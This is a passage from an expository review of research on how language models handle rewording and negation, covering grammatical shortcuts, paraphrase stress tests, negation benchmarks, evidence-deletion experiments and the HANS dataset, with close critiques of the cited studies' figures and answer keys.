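| Synonym | *Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to* | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | *Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with* | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent | *Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under* | 0.13 | 0.24 |
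| Paraphrase | *One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and* | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The high antonym score is a warning because the antonym prompt is meant to reverse the meaning. A model that relied on meaning should answer *France* less often when the sentence denies the connection. This model answered *France* as often as it did with the synonyms, so something other than the meaning must have produced the answer. Shaib and colleagues conclude that it was the grammatical pattern, which the two prompts share.

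In their example, though, the two reversals cancel out, because to *lack* a *detachment* is to be attached. *France* is therefore a reasonable answer. If the other antonym prompts work the same way, a high score on them is not evidence of a shortcut.

The disfluent and paraphrase scores are also evidence against an explanation based on grammar alone. The model scored 0.13 on the disfluent prompt, which has the right pattern but random words, and 0.84 on the paraphrase, which breaks the pattern but keeps the phrase *fundamental association*. The smaller models' scores follow the same order. *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, an MIT news article by Zewe, reports that models often gave the correct answer even when the question was complete nonsense. The three instruction-following models in this experiment scored at most 0.27 on such prompts.

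The fall from 0.94 to 0.40 is better evidence that the models tied wording to subject, and neither more parameters nor instruction training removed the fall. But the wording is vague, so it is hard to call this a mistake. During fine-tuning, only the form of the sentence indicated whether the model should name a country or something else. In one case, the model completed a sentence about Catalonia with *Spain* when the sentence followed the expected pattern. The model completed it with *province* when it followed a pattern that the training data used to say what kind of thing something is, and *province* is a sensible answer there.

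### Could the model have memorised the pairs?

An obvious objection is that the model simply remembers that Paris goes with France and ignores the rest of the prompt. That would explain the antonym score without any role for grammar. Shaib and colleagues reply that each explanation predicts a different set of scores:

| What the model has learned | Own area's pattern | Another area's pattern |
|---|---|---|
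| The task itself | High, except for antonym and disfluent prompts | The same |
| The pairs | High for every kind of prompt | High for every kind of prompt |
| The exact wording | High only for exact prompts | Not needed to identify this case |
| The words typical of an area | High for exact and synonym prompts, low for antonym and disfluent ones | Low |
| The grammatical pattern of an area | High for antonym and disfluent prompts too | Low |

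A model that had only memorised the pairs would do equally well with any area's pattern, and the OLMo-2 models didn't. This answers the simple form of the objection well, but a model could still have memorised each pair together with its usual kind of sentence, in which case its score would also fall when the sentence changes. The 13B scores don't match the last row either, since the antonym score is high but the disfluent score is low.

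Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same link in finished models whose training they hadn't controlled. On a task of labelling tweets as positive, negative or neutral, GPT-4o scored 0.69 with synonym prompts inside an area and 0.36 across areas. But here they counted a pattern as belonging to the area if the model had answered correctly with its exact wording, and as foreign if it hadn't. A model sensitive to wording for any reason will tend to do worse on close variants of prompts it has already failed, so the gap doesn't show that grammar was the cause. They themselves call the GPT-4o result speculative, because they don't know whether the model's training data included these tasks.

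The two-colour set D1,1 avoids linking scenes to particular constructions because it puts every scene into every type of construction. If all the training sentences about cars had the colour last and all those about shirts had it first, a model could learn a different rule for each object. It would score very well on new colours but might fail if a shirt sentence had the colour last.

### Making rewordings that keep the meaning

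All of these tests assume that the rewording leaves the right answer unchanged. One way to make sure is to write the alternative wordings as templates. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Patching*, a study of which parts of a small model carry out a given task. They had Anthropic's Claude draft the templates. They then read each one, corrected or rejected the bad ones, and used a simple script to fill in the slots. No model writes text at that last stage, so the dataset comes out the same every time.

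The tasks include questions about coloured objects. *What is brown?* becomes *Which item is brown?*, *a white dress* becomes *one white dress*, and the clauses that list the objects change places. Each prompt also has a partner in which the crucial detail is different, such as a scene with the colours swapped. A program checks every pair for five things:

1. The prompt ends with the same token as the original.
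2. The crucial name or object appears as many times as before.
3. The two partners differ only in the detail that is meant to differ.
4. The added words don't give away the answer.
5. The added words don't introduce a new source, such as a journalist or narrator.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues prefer fixed templates because a model that paraphrases freely may drop a modifier or replace a name with a pronoun, which would break the exact match between partners. Fixed templates also make the checks practical, including the lists of forbidden words.

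The last check appears to conflict with some of their templates. In a verb-agreement task, they place the original sentence inside a setting such as a biographer's account or a novel. This is harmless when the task is to choose between *is* and *are*, but it could change the answer in the two-colour data, because *The novel records that the car was red* doesn't imply that the car was red.

A person still needs to read the sentences, because checks of this kind can miss errors. *There was a car in front of a blue house that was red* would pass a count because it contains each object and colour exactly once, but it says that the house was red. For the two-colour sets, a researcher should write the logical formula for each new template and confirm that it gives each object the same colour as the original.

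Alternatively, a model can paraphrase each item freely. This gives far more variety, but the researcher has to check thousands of rewordings. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) tested two models with seven billion parameters on school science questions that each had rewritten for the other, and their accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points. The automatic checks required only that the new question be different and not too short. Navarro Carranza read some of the rewritten questions and found that the rewriting model had occasionally added or left out information, so part of the fall may come from faulty questions.

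In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used stricter checks. They discarded paraphrases that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. A model then judged whether the two questions asked for the same information, and a second model tested whether each question implied the other. People compared about 1,250 pairs and agreed that 92 to 98% of them asked the same thing, depending on the dataset. One weakness is that the first judge, GPT-4.1-mini, had also written the paraphrases.

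### How much accuracy does rewording cost?

Faghih and colleagues used these paraphrases to test 13 models on four sets of questions. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, every model's average accuracy fell, by between 3.3 and 6.4 points. GPT-4.1 dropped from 94.0% to 89.7%. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, five models improved.

This loss is close to the share of paraphrases that people rejected, so changes in meaning could explain some of it. They are less likely to explain all of it, because Faghih and colleagues repeated the analysis with several judges and reached the same conclusions. The averages also understate how much the answers varied. For some combinations of model and dataset, up to 47% of the groups of paraphrases received conflicting answers. Taking GPT-4.1's most common answer to each maths problem brought its score back to 93.6%, so it mostly failed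 on some wordings of a problem rather than on every wording.

Other ways of scoring produce larger drops. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) report in *The Wording Effect* that Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4% on GSM8K, but only 38.2% when a problem counted as correct only if the model answered the original and every rewording correctly. Like all-questions accuracy, this score falls as the number of rewordings grows. A model that is right 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets 20 wordings in a row right only 36% of the time. So the 38.2% doesn't mean that rewording a problem makes Phi-4 fail most of the time.

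Some of the rewordings were also drastic, such as turning a problem into a series of questions, and Thakur and colleagues didn't measure whether people agreed that the answers stayed the same. When they repeated the study with other models writing and checking the rewordings, the loss of correct answers was up to 12 points smaller, but the ranking of the tested models hardly changed. The comparison between models is therefore better supported than the exact size of the loss.

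Rewording doesn't always have a visible effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) gave four models dilemmas in which they had to choose whether to attend first to a living subject or to something else. A model rewrote 285 of the prompts, two judges accepted 262 of the rewrites, and the researchers read 50 and found no change of meaning. The rewording caused no statistically reliable shift in how often the models attended to the living subject first. However, overall rates can stay the same while individual choices change in both directions, so a researcher should also count how many answers changed. On the colour questions, for example, XLNet-large's accuracy stayed nearly the same while individual answers changed in both directions.

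## Adding negation

Unlike rewording, negation reverses the answer while leaving the sentence almost unchanged. Adding *not* before *red* in *The blue car was standing in front of a house that was red* changes the answer to *Was the house red?* from yes to no. The nearest-colour rule gets the negated sentence wrong because *red* is still the colour word closest to *house*.

Chaturvedi and colleagues call a change of this kind a *negation intervention*. In their notation, it turns a text T into a text n(T) such that:

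T, Q ⊨ ψ and n(T), Q ⊨ ¬ψ

Here Q is the question and ψ is the answer that the original text supports. The altered text supports the opposite answer, so a model that follows the text must change its answer. A model that always answers no is perfectly consistent on reworded questions, but it is wrong on exactly one question in every negated pair.

### Reversing an answer with and without "not"

Researchers have reversed answers in several ways, and they make different demands on a model:

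| Kind of change | Text | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple negation | *The blue car was standing in front of a house that was not red* | *Was the house red?* | No |
| Contrastive negation | *Blue was not the colour of the car but of the house* | *Was the car blue?* | No |
| Contrastive negation | The same sentence | *Was the house blue?* | Yes |
| New facts, without "not" | A door was open, so the killers may have been invited in (in the original, someone had apparently kicked it in) | *Was the house broken into?* | No |

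Simple negation denies one property of one object. Contrastive negation denies a property of one object and gives it to another, so the model has to work out the *scope* of "not", the part of the sentence it applies to. The last kind needs no negative word. For example, the model has to infer from an open door that nobody broke in.

### A closer look at the contrast template

The two-colour set D1,1 has five contrast templates, one for each scene. The template about the car and the house doesn't give the car's colour, so the answer to *Was the car red?* is "no" only under the closed-world assumption.

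It isn't clear how the answer key treats *Was the car red?* According to Chaturvedi and Asher, a model has to answer four questions about each sentence in D1,1, and every set has equal numbers of yes and no answers. For a contrast sentence made from the pair red and blue, the answer to *Was the house blue?* is yes, and the answers to *Was the car blue?* and *Was the house red?* are no. The numbers are equal only if the answer to *Was the car red?* is yes. So either these sentences have fewer than four questions, or the car is marked as red in the key because the program had assigned it that colour, which the sentence never mentions.

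The effect on scores would be small in either case. Contrast sentences make up 24 of the 440 test sentences, or 5.5%. If the answer key wrongly had "yes" for them, a model that read every sentence correctly would lose 1.4 points of ordinary accuracy and 5.5 points of all-questions accuracy. Mistral-7B's all-questions accuracy on D1,1 was 78.4%, so most of its failures must have another cause.

One of the printed formulas also contains a mistake. For *[colour 2] was not the colour of the glass but of the table*, the formula gives the table colour 1 instead of colour 2. If the same mistake were in the data, correct translations of six of the 440 test sentences would be marked wrong.

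The mistake probably didn't affect the yes/no questions. If it had, it would have reversed the answer to at least one question about each of those six sentences, and a model that read the sentences correctly would have scored at most about 99.65%. BERT-large scored 99.8% after fine-tuning on windows and doors, whose formula is correct. This reasoning assumes that the questions were about the same 440 sentences.

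The released data settle only part of this. *pred arg*, a Hugging Face dataset with sentences of the same kind, includes the car-and-house contrast sentence six times, once for each colour of the house. The duplicates are gone, and each formula correctly leaves the car's colour open. But the dataset pairs sentences with formulas and has no questions, so it can't show the answer key's entry for *Was the car red?* Anyone reusing D1,1 would need to check this in the synthetic datasets folder of akshay107's *nl-to-fol*, the release the paper links to.

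Even with a clean answer key, D1,1 is a weak test of negation. Chaturvedi and Asher write in their limitations section that they did not test how logical operators such as "not" affect predicate-argument structure. They report no separate score for the contrast templates, and a model that got every contrast question wrong could still score about 95% on the whole set.

BERT-large's 99.8% leaves room for only about four errors, so it must have answered nearly all the contrast questions correctly. But its training data included the same construction with a window and a door, so it could have learned to assign the colour to the second object in sentences of this form, without using "not". Adding *Blue was the colour of the car but not of the house* would be a simple test, because this sentence has the same twelve words but reverses both answers.

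### Perfect on templates, much worse on stories

Chaturvedi and colleagues tested negation on two kinds of text. They first inserted "not" into their two-colour sentences, as in "the house that was not red". OpenAI's InstructGPT models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 answered every question correctly.

For the other test, they took 275 yes/no questions from CoQA, whose questions are about short stories and articles, and rewrote the passage containing each answer to reverse it. The table gives the results in percent. Because the two correct answers are opposites, a model that gives the same answer both times gets exactly one right. The last column shows how often this happened, calculated from how often exactly one answer was right and assuming that every answer was yes or no.

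| Model | Original story | Rewritten story | Both right | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 78.2 | 58.9 | 41.5 | 54.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 94.2 | 72.7 | 67.3 | 32.3 |
| text-davinci-002 | 88.0 | 61.1 | 53.5 | 42.1 |
| text-davinci-003 | 94.2 | 61.5 | 56.7 | 42.3 |

text-davinci-003 had a perfect score on negated templates but scored only 61.5% on rewritten stories, and it gave its original answer about four times in ten. RoBERTa-large, a far smaller model, did better on the rewritten stories, though it had the advantage of fine-tuning on CoQA.

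Most of the rewritten stories don't test "not", so they are weak evidence that the model understands the word in simple sentences but mishandles it in longer ones. Only 72 of the 275 changes added or removed "no" or "not", and only about 25 did so without other changes, for example by turning *six corn plants* into *but no corn plants*. Chaturvedi and colleagues avoided simple insertions because these often spoiled the flow of the story, which could itself have given the model a clue.

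They ran the same test on 159 questions from HotpotQA, and text-davinci-003's score fell from 90.0% to 59.7%. A typical question asks whether two people had the same nationality, and the rewriting changes *American* to *Australian*. None of these changes could be made by adding "not", so a model that fails here has missed a changed fact rather than a negation.

Chaturvedi and colleagues say that the models could generally handle the 25 or so simple cases, which implies that the difficulty lay in the more elaborate ones. Their figures for RoBERTa-large make this doubtful. It failed to switch its answer in 73 cases that it had originally got right, and six of these were simple. It therefore failed on 24% of the simple cases (6 of about 25) and 27% of the others (67 of about 250). With so few simple cases the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that a plain "not" in a story was much easier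 for this model.

Some of the rewritten answers are also debatable. If an open door only means that someone may have invited the killers in, the text doesn't establish that nobody broke into the house, so "Not necessarily" would be a fair answer, as it was for the unmentioned second car.

The two tests therefore differ in the length of the text, the way the answer is reversed, the amount of inference and the certainty of the answer key. The gap is good evidence that a perfect score on negated templates doesn't predict how a model handles a story whose facts have changed, but it doesn't show which difference is responsible. Putting the sentence about the house that was not red into the middle of a story would isolate the effect of length.

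### When "not" gives away the answer

The perfect score on the templates might come from a shortcut. If a researcher negates a colour and then asks about that colour, the answer is always no, so a model could get every such question right by answering no whenever the text contains "not". Chaturvedi and colleagues don't say how many negated sentences they used or whether they also asked about the other object, so we can't rule this out.

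Some models do behave this way. In *This is not a Dataset*, García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023) generated 381,300 sentences from templates and asked models to label each one true or false. They took the facts from WordNet, a database of English words and the relations between them, which records, for example, that a bill is part of a bird. To make false statements, they replaced one of the terms with an unrelated one, in this case *human body*.

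Each fact then gives four kinds of sentence. The table shows an example of each kind, with the percentage that each of three models labelled correctly without fine-tuning. LLaMA-65B had only been pretrained, while Vicuna-13B had also been trained as a chatbot and Flan-T5-xxl had also been trained on instructions.

| Example | Correct label | LLaMA-65B | Vicuna-13B | Flan-T5-xxl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
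| *Bills are commonly part of birds* | True | 96.3 | 83.1 | 86.1 |
| *Bills are never part of birds* | False | 3.1 | 85.1 | 96.1 |
| *Bills are commonly part of human bodies* | False | 1.3 | 78.0 | 94.6 |
| *Bills are never part of human bodies* | True | 99.3 | 2.6 | 6.2 |

LLaMA-65B labelled almost everything true. Flan-T5-xxl's results look far better, but the last row shows that it labelled nearly every negative sentence false, regardless of content. If the dataset had consisted of only the first three rows, we might have concluded that it understood negation very well.

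Results on sentences about synonyms and antonyms confirm this. Flan-T5-xxl correctly labelled 98% of negated statements about synonyms, which are false in this dataset. It correctly labelled only 22 to 26% of negated statements about antonyms, which are true, such as one denying that expenditure and income are the same thing.

The template for the antonym sentences creates such a cue. Every negative sentence is true and every affirmative one is false, even when an unrelated word replaces one of the antonyms, because neither expenditure nor wood is the same thing as income. A model trained only on these sentences could score 100% by using only the presence or absence of negation.

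To prevent this, a researcher has to make "not" equally common with both answers, as Clark and colleagues did. In the two-colour data, we can use scope to get the same effect. The question in every row below is *Was the car red?*

| Sentence | "Not" | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| *The red car was in front of the blue house* | Absent | Yes |
| *The blue car was in front of the red house* | Absent | No |
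| *The red car was not in front of the blue house* | Present | Yes |
| *The car in front of the blue house was not red* | Present | No |

In the third sentence, "not" negates the car's position but not its colour. A model that answers "no" whenever "not" appears gets this sentence wrong. The two questions about blue in the contrast template also expose this shortcut.

### What fine-tuning on negated sentences achieved

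One possible remedy is to train on more negated sentences. According to Chaturvedi and colleagues, Kassner and Schütze (2020) trained models on negated and ordinary examples and concluded that models of this type don't learn what negation means. Hosseini and colleagues (2021) later used a different training method to improve the results on the same negated examples.

García-Ferrero and colleagues had enough data to try this on a much larger scale. They divided their sentences by fact, so that all the sentences about bills and birds were in the same part:

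| Part | Facts | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 2,876 | 268,505 |
| Development | 244 | 22,514 |
| Test | 980 | 90,281 |

(The paper prints 2,514 for the development set, but the three parts add up to 381,300 only with 22,514.)

Fine-tuning raised Vicuna-13B's accuracy from 57.8% to 95.7% and Flan-T5-xxl's from 66.1% to 94.1%. Vicuna-13B also rose from 0.2% to 81.2% on a stricter score, which counts a fact only if the model's answers to all the sentences about it are consistent. Both models agreed with the answer key more often than two native speakers did, who matched it on 91% and 89% of a sample of 220 sentences. The models may therefore have learned some of the dataset's conventions as well as the meaning of its sentences.

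The test put new facts into templates already used in training, so García-Ferrero and colleagues also trained Vicuna-13B on selected kinds of sentence. *Clausal* negation applies to the whole statement, as in *Kissing is not commonly done by engineers*. *Sub-clausal* negation applies to part of it, as in *Bricks are made of clay in no context*. *Verbal* negation is attached to the verb. The table gives the percentage of correct labels for some of these runs.

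| Training sentences | Affirmative | Clausal | Sub-clausal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 95.5 | 96.0 | 95.7 |
| Only affirmative | 95.7 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Only negative | 4.5 | 96.1 | 95.8 |
| Affirmative and clausal | 95.8 | 96.1 | 34.6 |
| Affirmative and verbal | 95.4 | 95.5 | 79.5 |
| Affirmative and sub-clausal | 96.0 | 95.1 | 95.7 |

When trained only on affirmative sentences, the model labelled negative sentences as if the negation weren't there, and when trained only on negative sentences, it labelled affirmative ones as if they were negated. García-Ferrero and colleagues take this as a serious failure to understand negation, and it is also what we should expect from the data. If every training sentence is negative, the rule "call a true fact false" works, and nothing in the training shows that the rule should depend on a negative word.

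In the other rows, training on clausal negation did not carry over to sub-clausal negation, where the model scored well below chance, but training on sub-clausal negation carried over almost completely to clausal negation. Training on each of two further kinds of negation also carried over to all the rest, with scores of at least 94.9%. The conclusion that fine-tuning doesn't lead to generalisation is therefore too strong for these results. It better fits another experiment, in which García-Ferrero and colleagues trained the model on one of their 11 relation patterns at a time and no pattern carried over successfully to all the others.

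The table's comparison of verbal and clausal negation calls for caution. The two test sets must contain nearly the same sentences, because scores on them differ by at most 0.3 points for every version of the model. Yet the model scored 79.5% on sub-clausal negation after training on one and 34.6% after training on the other. Either a few extra training sentences made a very large difference, or scores vary widely between training runs. Repeating the runs with several random seeds would show which.

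### How newer models process "not"

Two studies from 2026 looked inside models to find out why negation still causes errors. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) put 162 questions into four templates to make 648 pairs of prompts, such as *An animal that is an amphibian is a* and *An animal that is not an amphibian is a*. Each pair came with two possible next words, such as *frog* and *mammal*, and the study checked which one the model gave a higher probability.

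Six open models chose correctly for 91.8 to 96.5% of the positive prompts but only 45.2 to 57.6% of the negative ones. A model that ignored "not" would have kept preferring *frog* and scored under 10% on the negative prompts, far below these near-chance results. Zhou and colleagues also found that "not" moved the preference in the right direction in at least 95% of pairs, though often not far enough to change which answer the model preferred.

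They traced part of the problem to *attention*, the mechanism that carries information from one word to another. In the models' later layers, some attention promoted words that often occur with *amphibian*, even when the prompt contained "not". When they blocked attention from a certain layer onwards, accuracy on negative prompts rose from 45.2% to 65.9% for Mistral-7B and from 50.5% to 67.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. These are the best results from all the layers they tried, so the figures somewhat overstate the improvement, and about a third of the answers were still wrong.

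Zhou and colleagues then asked how a model reaches a correct answer. It could *suppress* words related to the negated concept, or *construct* a meaning for the whole phrase, so that "not gas" leads to *solid*. They looked at the words that attention in the middle layers promoted or suppressed, and used another model to judge whether these words were related to the phrase. They found constructed meanings in over 80% of examples and suppression in over 30%, and concluded that construction matters more. The comparison is a little uneven, because far more words count as related to "not in Asia" than to "in Asia".

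*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim et al., 2026) tested eight more recent models on questions like *What is not the capital of Spain?* It used 105,048 examples, built from six existing benchmarks using *not*, *n't*, *never* and *by no means*. When a model had answered the ordinary form of a question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated form in 37 to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The figure was 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

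A person who saw one of these strange questions might assume that "not" was a typing error. Some of the models' repeated answers may come from a similar reading, but two patterns suggest that this doesn't explain all of them. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it. They also often gave certain answers to negated questions, such as *Paris* for a capital city, and were especially likely to fail when their usual answer was the one they had to avoid.

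Yoon and colleagues studied the mechanism mainly in Gemma 3-12B, an open model from Google. They found that "not" leads to three changes:

1. Attention that retrieves the original answer, *Madrid*, becomes weaker.
2. Attention that carries the type of answer, a city, becomes stronger.
3. Certain *neurons*, the small units that process information within a layer, promote a favourite answer of that type, such as *Paris*.

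The same changes occurred when the model failed, but were weaker. In one part of the model, attention to the word that identifies the answer, such as *Spain*, fell from 36.3% to 8.6% in successful cases and from 38.1% to 17.2% in failed ones.

Yoon and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't suppress the original answer strongly enough, but their interventions give at least as much evidence for the third change. When they removed what the selected attention retrieved about the original answer in failed cases, the model still repeated that answer 94.9% of the time. When they doubled the effect of "not" on the selected neurons, the repeats fell to 58.6%. They had chosen these neurons for their effect on the gap between the two answers, so the neurons may push *Madrid* down as well as *Paris* up.

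Zhou and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues both find that models suppress some answers and promote others, but they disagree about where the promoted answer comes from. Zhou and colleagues find that it follows from the meaning of the negated phrase, while Yoon and colleagues find that it is mostly a fixed default. Differences between the prompts could explain the disagreement. "Not a gas" leaves few alternatives, so it has something like a meaning of its own, whereas "not the capital of Spain" leaves every other city.

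### Training a stronger response to "not"

Since "not" already moves the model's preferences in a useful direction, Yoon and colleagues trained the model to move further the same way. Their method, *Adaptive Logit Inversion Training*, starts from the scores that the model gives to each possible first word of the answer:

target scores = original scores + β × (negated scores − original scores)

The part in brackets is the change that "not" already causes, and β sets how much the method enlarges it. The method picks the smallest β, starting from 1, that puts another word ahead of the original answer by a set fraction of the original lead.

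Suppose *Madrid* scores 10 and *Paris* 6 on the ordinary question, and they score 8 and 7 on the negated one. *Madrid*'s original lead is 4, so if the fraction is a half, *Paris* has to lead by 2. Setting β = 2 doubles the change in each score, so *Madrid* gets 10 − 4 = 6 and *Paris* gets 6 + 2 = 8, which is just enough. A more confident original answer has a bigger lead, so it needs a bigger correction. The researchers then train the model to match these targets, with a penalty for changing its answers to ordinary questions.

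They trained Gemma 3-12B on questions from one benchmark, PopQA, and compared the method with three others. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model a particular alternative answer. *Unlikelihood training* makes the original answer less probable, and *direct preference optimisation* teaches the model to prefer one answer to another. In the table, diversity is 100% minus the share of the most common answer of each type.

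| Training | Changed answer, PopQA | Changed answer, other benchmarks | Right type of answer, other benchmarks | Diversity, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 46.9 | 96.6 | 90.9 |
| Adaptive Logit Inversion | 96.6 | 85.0 | 97.6 | 86.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 96.8 | 86.5 | 99.1 | 8.0 |
| Unlikelihood | 99.9 | 89.4 | 57.7 | 75.2 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 100.0 | 99.2 | 52.6 | 73.6 |

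Yoon and colleagues' own method came last of the four on how often the answer changed, but the other three had faults that this measure misses. Unlikelihood training and direct preference optimisation often produced the wrong type of answer, such as something else when the answer should have been a city. Ordinary fine-tuning produced the right type but gave the same answer about 92% of the time, so the model had learned the shortcut of repeating one answer.

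That shortcut fails when the favourite is the answer to avoid. In those cases, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 18.8%. Adaptive Logit Inversion raised it to 40.2%, so even the better method repeated the forbidden answer in more than half of them.

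## Finding out which rule the model learned

A low score on new templates shows that the model's rule doesn't work there, but several rules can produce the same low score. Here are the answers that three of them give about *The car that was next to the green house was red*:

| Question | Correct answer | Nearest colour | Always say no | Say yes if the colour appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Was the car red?* | Yes | No | No | Yes |
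| *Was the car green?* | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Was the house green?* | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Was the house red?* | No | No | No | Yes |

Each of the three rules gets two of the four questions right. Their individual answers differ, but a model might follow another rule that gives the same answers as one of them, or it might make a mistake because of a word it rarely saw in training. To identify a rule, researchers need a test on which the likely candidates give different answers. They can build one by changing the text, the training data or the activity inside the model.

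### Deleting the evidence

If a model bases its answer on a particular sentence, deleting that sentence should change the answer. Chaturvedi and colleagues tested this on the stories in CoQA, where annotators had marked the passage that supports each answer. They first cut off each story after the marked passage, because later sentences sometimes repeated the information. Then they deleted every sentence that contained part of the passage, which made "unknown" the correct answer.

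The table shows how often three models gave the original answer, in percent.

| Model | Evidence present | Evidence deleted | Evidence deleted, answer placed in a new sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 72.1 | 57.8 | 46.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 77.3 | 55.7 | 32.0 |
| XLNet-large | 78.5 | 44.3 | 42.4 |

How the stories were altered complicates the seemingly damning results in the middle column. These models answer most questions by selecting a stretch of the text, so they can't give an answer that has been deleted. When the deletion removed the answer, Chaturvedi and colleagues therefore put it back at the end of the story. In their example, which asks where Alan goes after work, the altered story reads *Alan works in an office. park.* They did this in 5,351 of the 7,271 test cases (74%).

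RoBERTa-large may have used the evidence when it was there and picked out the stray word at the end of the story when it wasn't, since such a word is easy to spot. To check this, Chaturvedi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write a full sentence around each missing answer, and the model's figure fell from 55.7% to 32.0%. The effect was stronger on HotpotQA, where deleting the evidence and adding the bare answer raised RoBERTa-large's score from 64.5% to 70.0%, but putting the answer in a sentence lowered it to 18.4%.

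Even with the new sentences, RoBERTa-large answered "unknown" only 22% of the time. But "unknown" was the right answer to just 1.3% of the questions in CoQA's training set, so the model had few examples from which to learn when to use it. The experiment is good evidence that these models guess when they should decline to answer, but weaker evidence about how they answer when the text contains the information they need.

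Chaturvedi and colleagues suspect that a model asked for the colour of something looks for a colour word near where the text mentions it, which is similar to the nearest-colour rule. The deletion test could check this directly on their two-colour sentences, but they didn't run it on those. If we delete the car's colour, we get *The car was standing in front of a blue house*. A model following the nearest-colour rule would say that the car was blue, and nobody would have to put an answer back.

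### Training a model to notice that evidence is missing

Chaturvedi and colleagues also trained the models on altered stories, with "unknown" as the correct answer whenever the evidence was gone. RoBERTa-large then gave the original answer in only 5.0% of the cases where the evidence had been deleted, and its score on intact stories barely changed (77.7% before, 76.9% after).

The models were trained only on the version with bare answers, so they could have learned to say "unknown" whenever a story ended in a stray word. The generated sentences test for this. RoBERTa-large passed, giving the original answer in only 5.7% of these cases. BERT-large gave it in 32.9%, compared with 5.1% when the answer stood alone, so it had probably relied partly on the stray word.

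The remedy had other limits. XLNet-large began to answer "unknown" too often, with its share of such answers rising from 2.6% to 10.7% on shortened stories that still contained the evidence. Teaching the models that evidence can be missing also made no significant difference on stories whose facts the researchers had reversed, and it didn't fix the models' trouble with matching properties to objects.

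### Making the shortcut fail on purpose

To build HANS, McCoy and colleagues started with three shortcuts they expected models to use when deciding whether one sentence implies another and, for each one, wrote templates on which it gives the wrong answer.

| Shortcut | Which sentences it treats as implied | Example where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made of words from the first | *The doctor was paid by the actor* doesn't imply *The doctor paid the actor* |
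| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of words from the first | *The doctor near the actor danced* doesn't imply *The actor danced* |
| Constituent | Any complete grammatical unit of the first | *If the artist slept, the actor ran* doesn't imply *The artist slept* |

They had reason to expect these shortcuts. In MultiNLI (MNLI), they counted 2,158 examples that fit the overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. About half of those 261 have a negation in the first sentence but not in the second, so a model could treat "not" as a cue in those cases and keep the shortcut for everything else.

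For each shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where it works and five where it fails, and generated 1,000 examples from each template. They tested BERT and three older kinds of model, all trained on MNLI. The models were nearly always right when the shortcut worked, but mostly scored below 10% when it failed, although guessing would have given 50%.

Scores that far below chance are much more informative than a score of 50%. A model that guesses gets about half the answers right, and only a model that consistently applies a wrong rule gets nearly all of them wrong. People could solve the examples. Three linguists averaged 97%. Crowd workers averaged 76%, and their accuracy was almost the same whether the shortcut worked or failed.

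HANS is less useful for identifying which of the three shortcuts a model uses. Any unbroken run of words from a sentence is also a set of words from that sentence, so a model using only the overlap shortcut would fail on all three groups. One of the older models can only use overlap, because it has no access to word order. BERT's results were more mixed. It got 39% right on one kind of sentence with *and*, 50% on clauses after words like *unless*, and 0% on pairs that swap subject and object. It seems to have made exceptions to a broad rule, but we can't tell from the scores what the exceptions were.

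### Fine-tuning can introduce the shortcut

BERT's score of 0% on examples with swapped subjects and objects is odd, because earlier work had found that BERT can tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the model probably had this information but hadn't learned from MNLI how to use it.

In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) found more direct support for this. They turned each pair of sentences into a prompt with a blank, which RoBERTa-large could fill with *yes*, *maybe* or *no* without any fine-tuning. Then they fine-tuned the model on 512 MNLI examples per label.

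| Version of RoBERTa-large | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 51.1 | 62.6 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 84.3 | 54.8 |
| After fine-tuning with a penalty for changing the model | 82.7 | 60.2 |

Fine-tuning improved the model on MNLI and made it worse on HANS. In the overlap group, its accuracy rose to 100% where the shortcut gives the right answer and fell below 10% where the shortcut gives the wrong one. The model therefore learned the shortcut from the fine-tuning data.

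The penalty in the last row grows with the squared distance between each parameter and its value before fine-tuning:

penalty = (λ/2) × Σ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a parameter's current value, θᵢ* is its pretrained value and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty recovered 5.4 of the 7.8 points lost on HANS but lowered MNLI accuracy by 1.6 points. The original model's score of 62.6% was only moderately better than chance. Still, anyone who fine-tunes a model on templates should test it before training as well as after, or they may blame pretraining for a shortcut that their own data taught.

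### What training on HANS-like examples fixed

McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples from the HANS templates to MNLI, about 8% of MNLI's size, and retrained the models. BERT then did very well on HANS, and its MNLI score rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. But BERT could have memorised the 30 kinds of template, so they repeated the training five times, leaving out six kinds each time, and tested the models on the kinds left out.

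The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent on some of the kinds left out.

| Example | Does the first imply the second? | Trained on MNLI only | With other HANS-like examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The senators mentioned the artist* / *The artist mentioned the senators* | No | 0 | 100 |
| *The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor* / *The senator saw the actor* | No | 1 | 93 |
| *The senators were helped by the managers* / *The senators helped the managers* | No | 0 | 0 |
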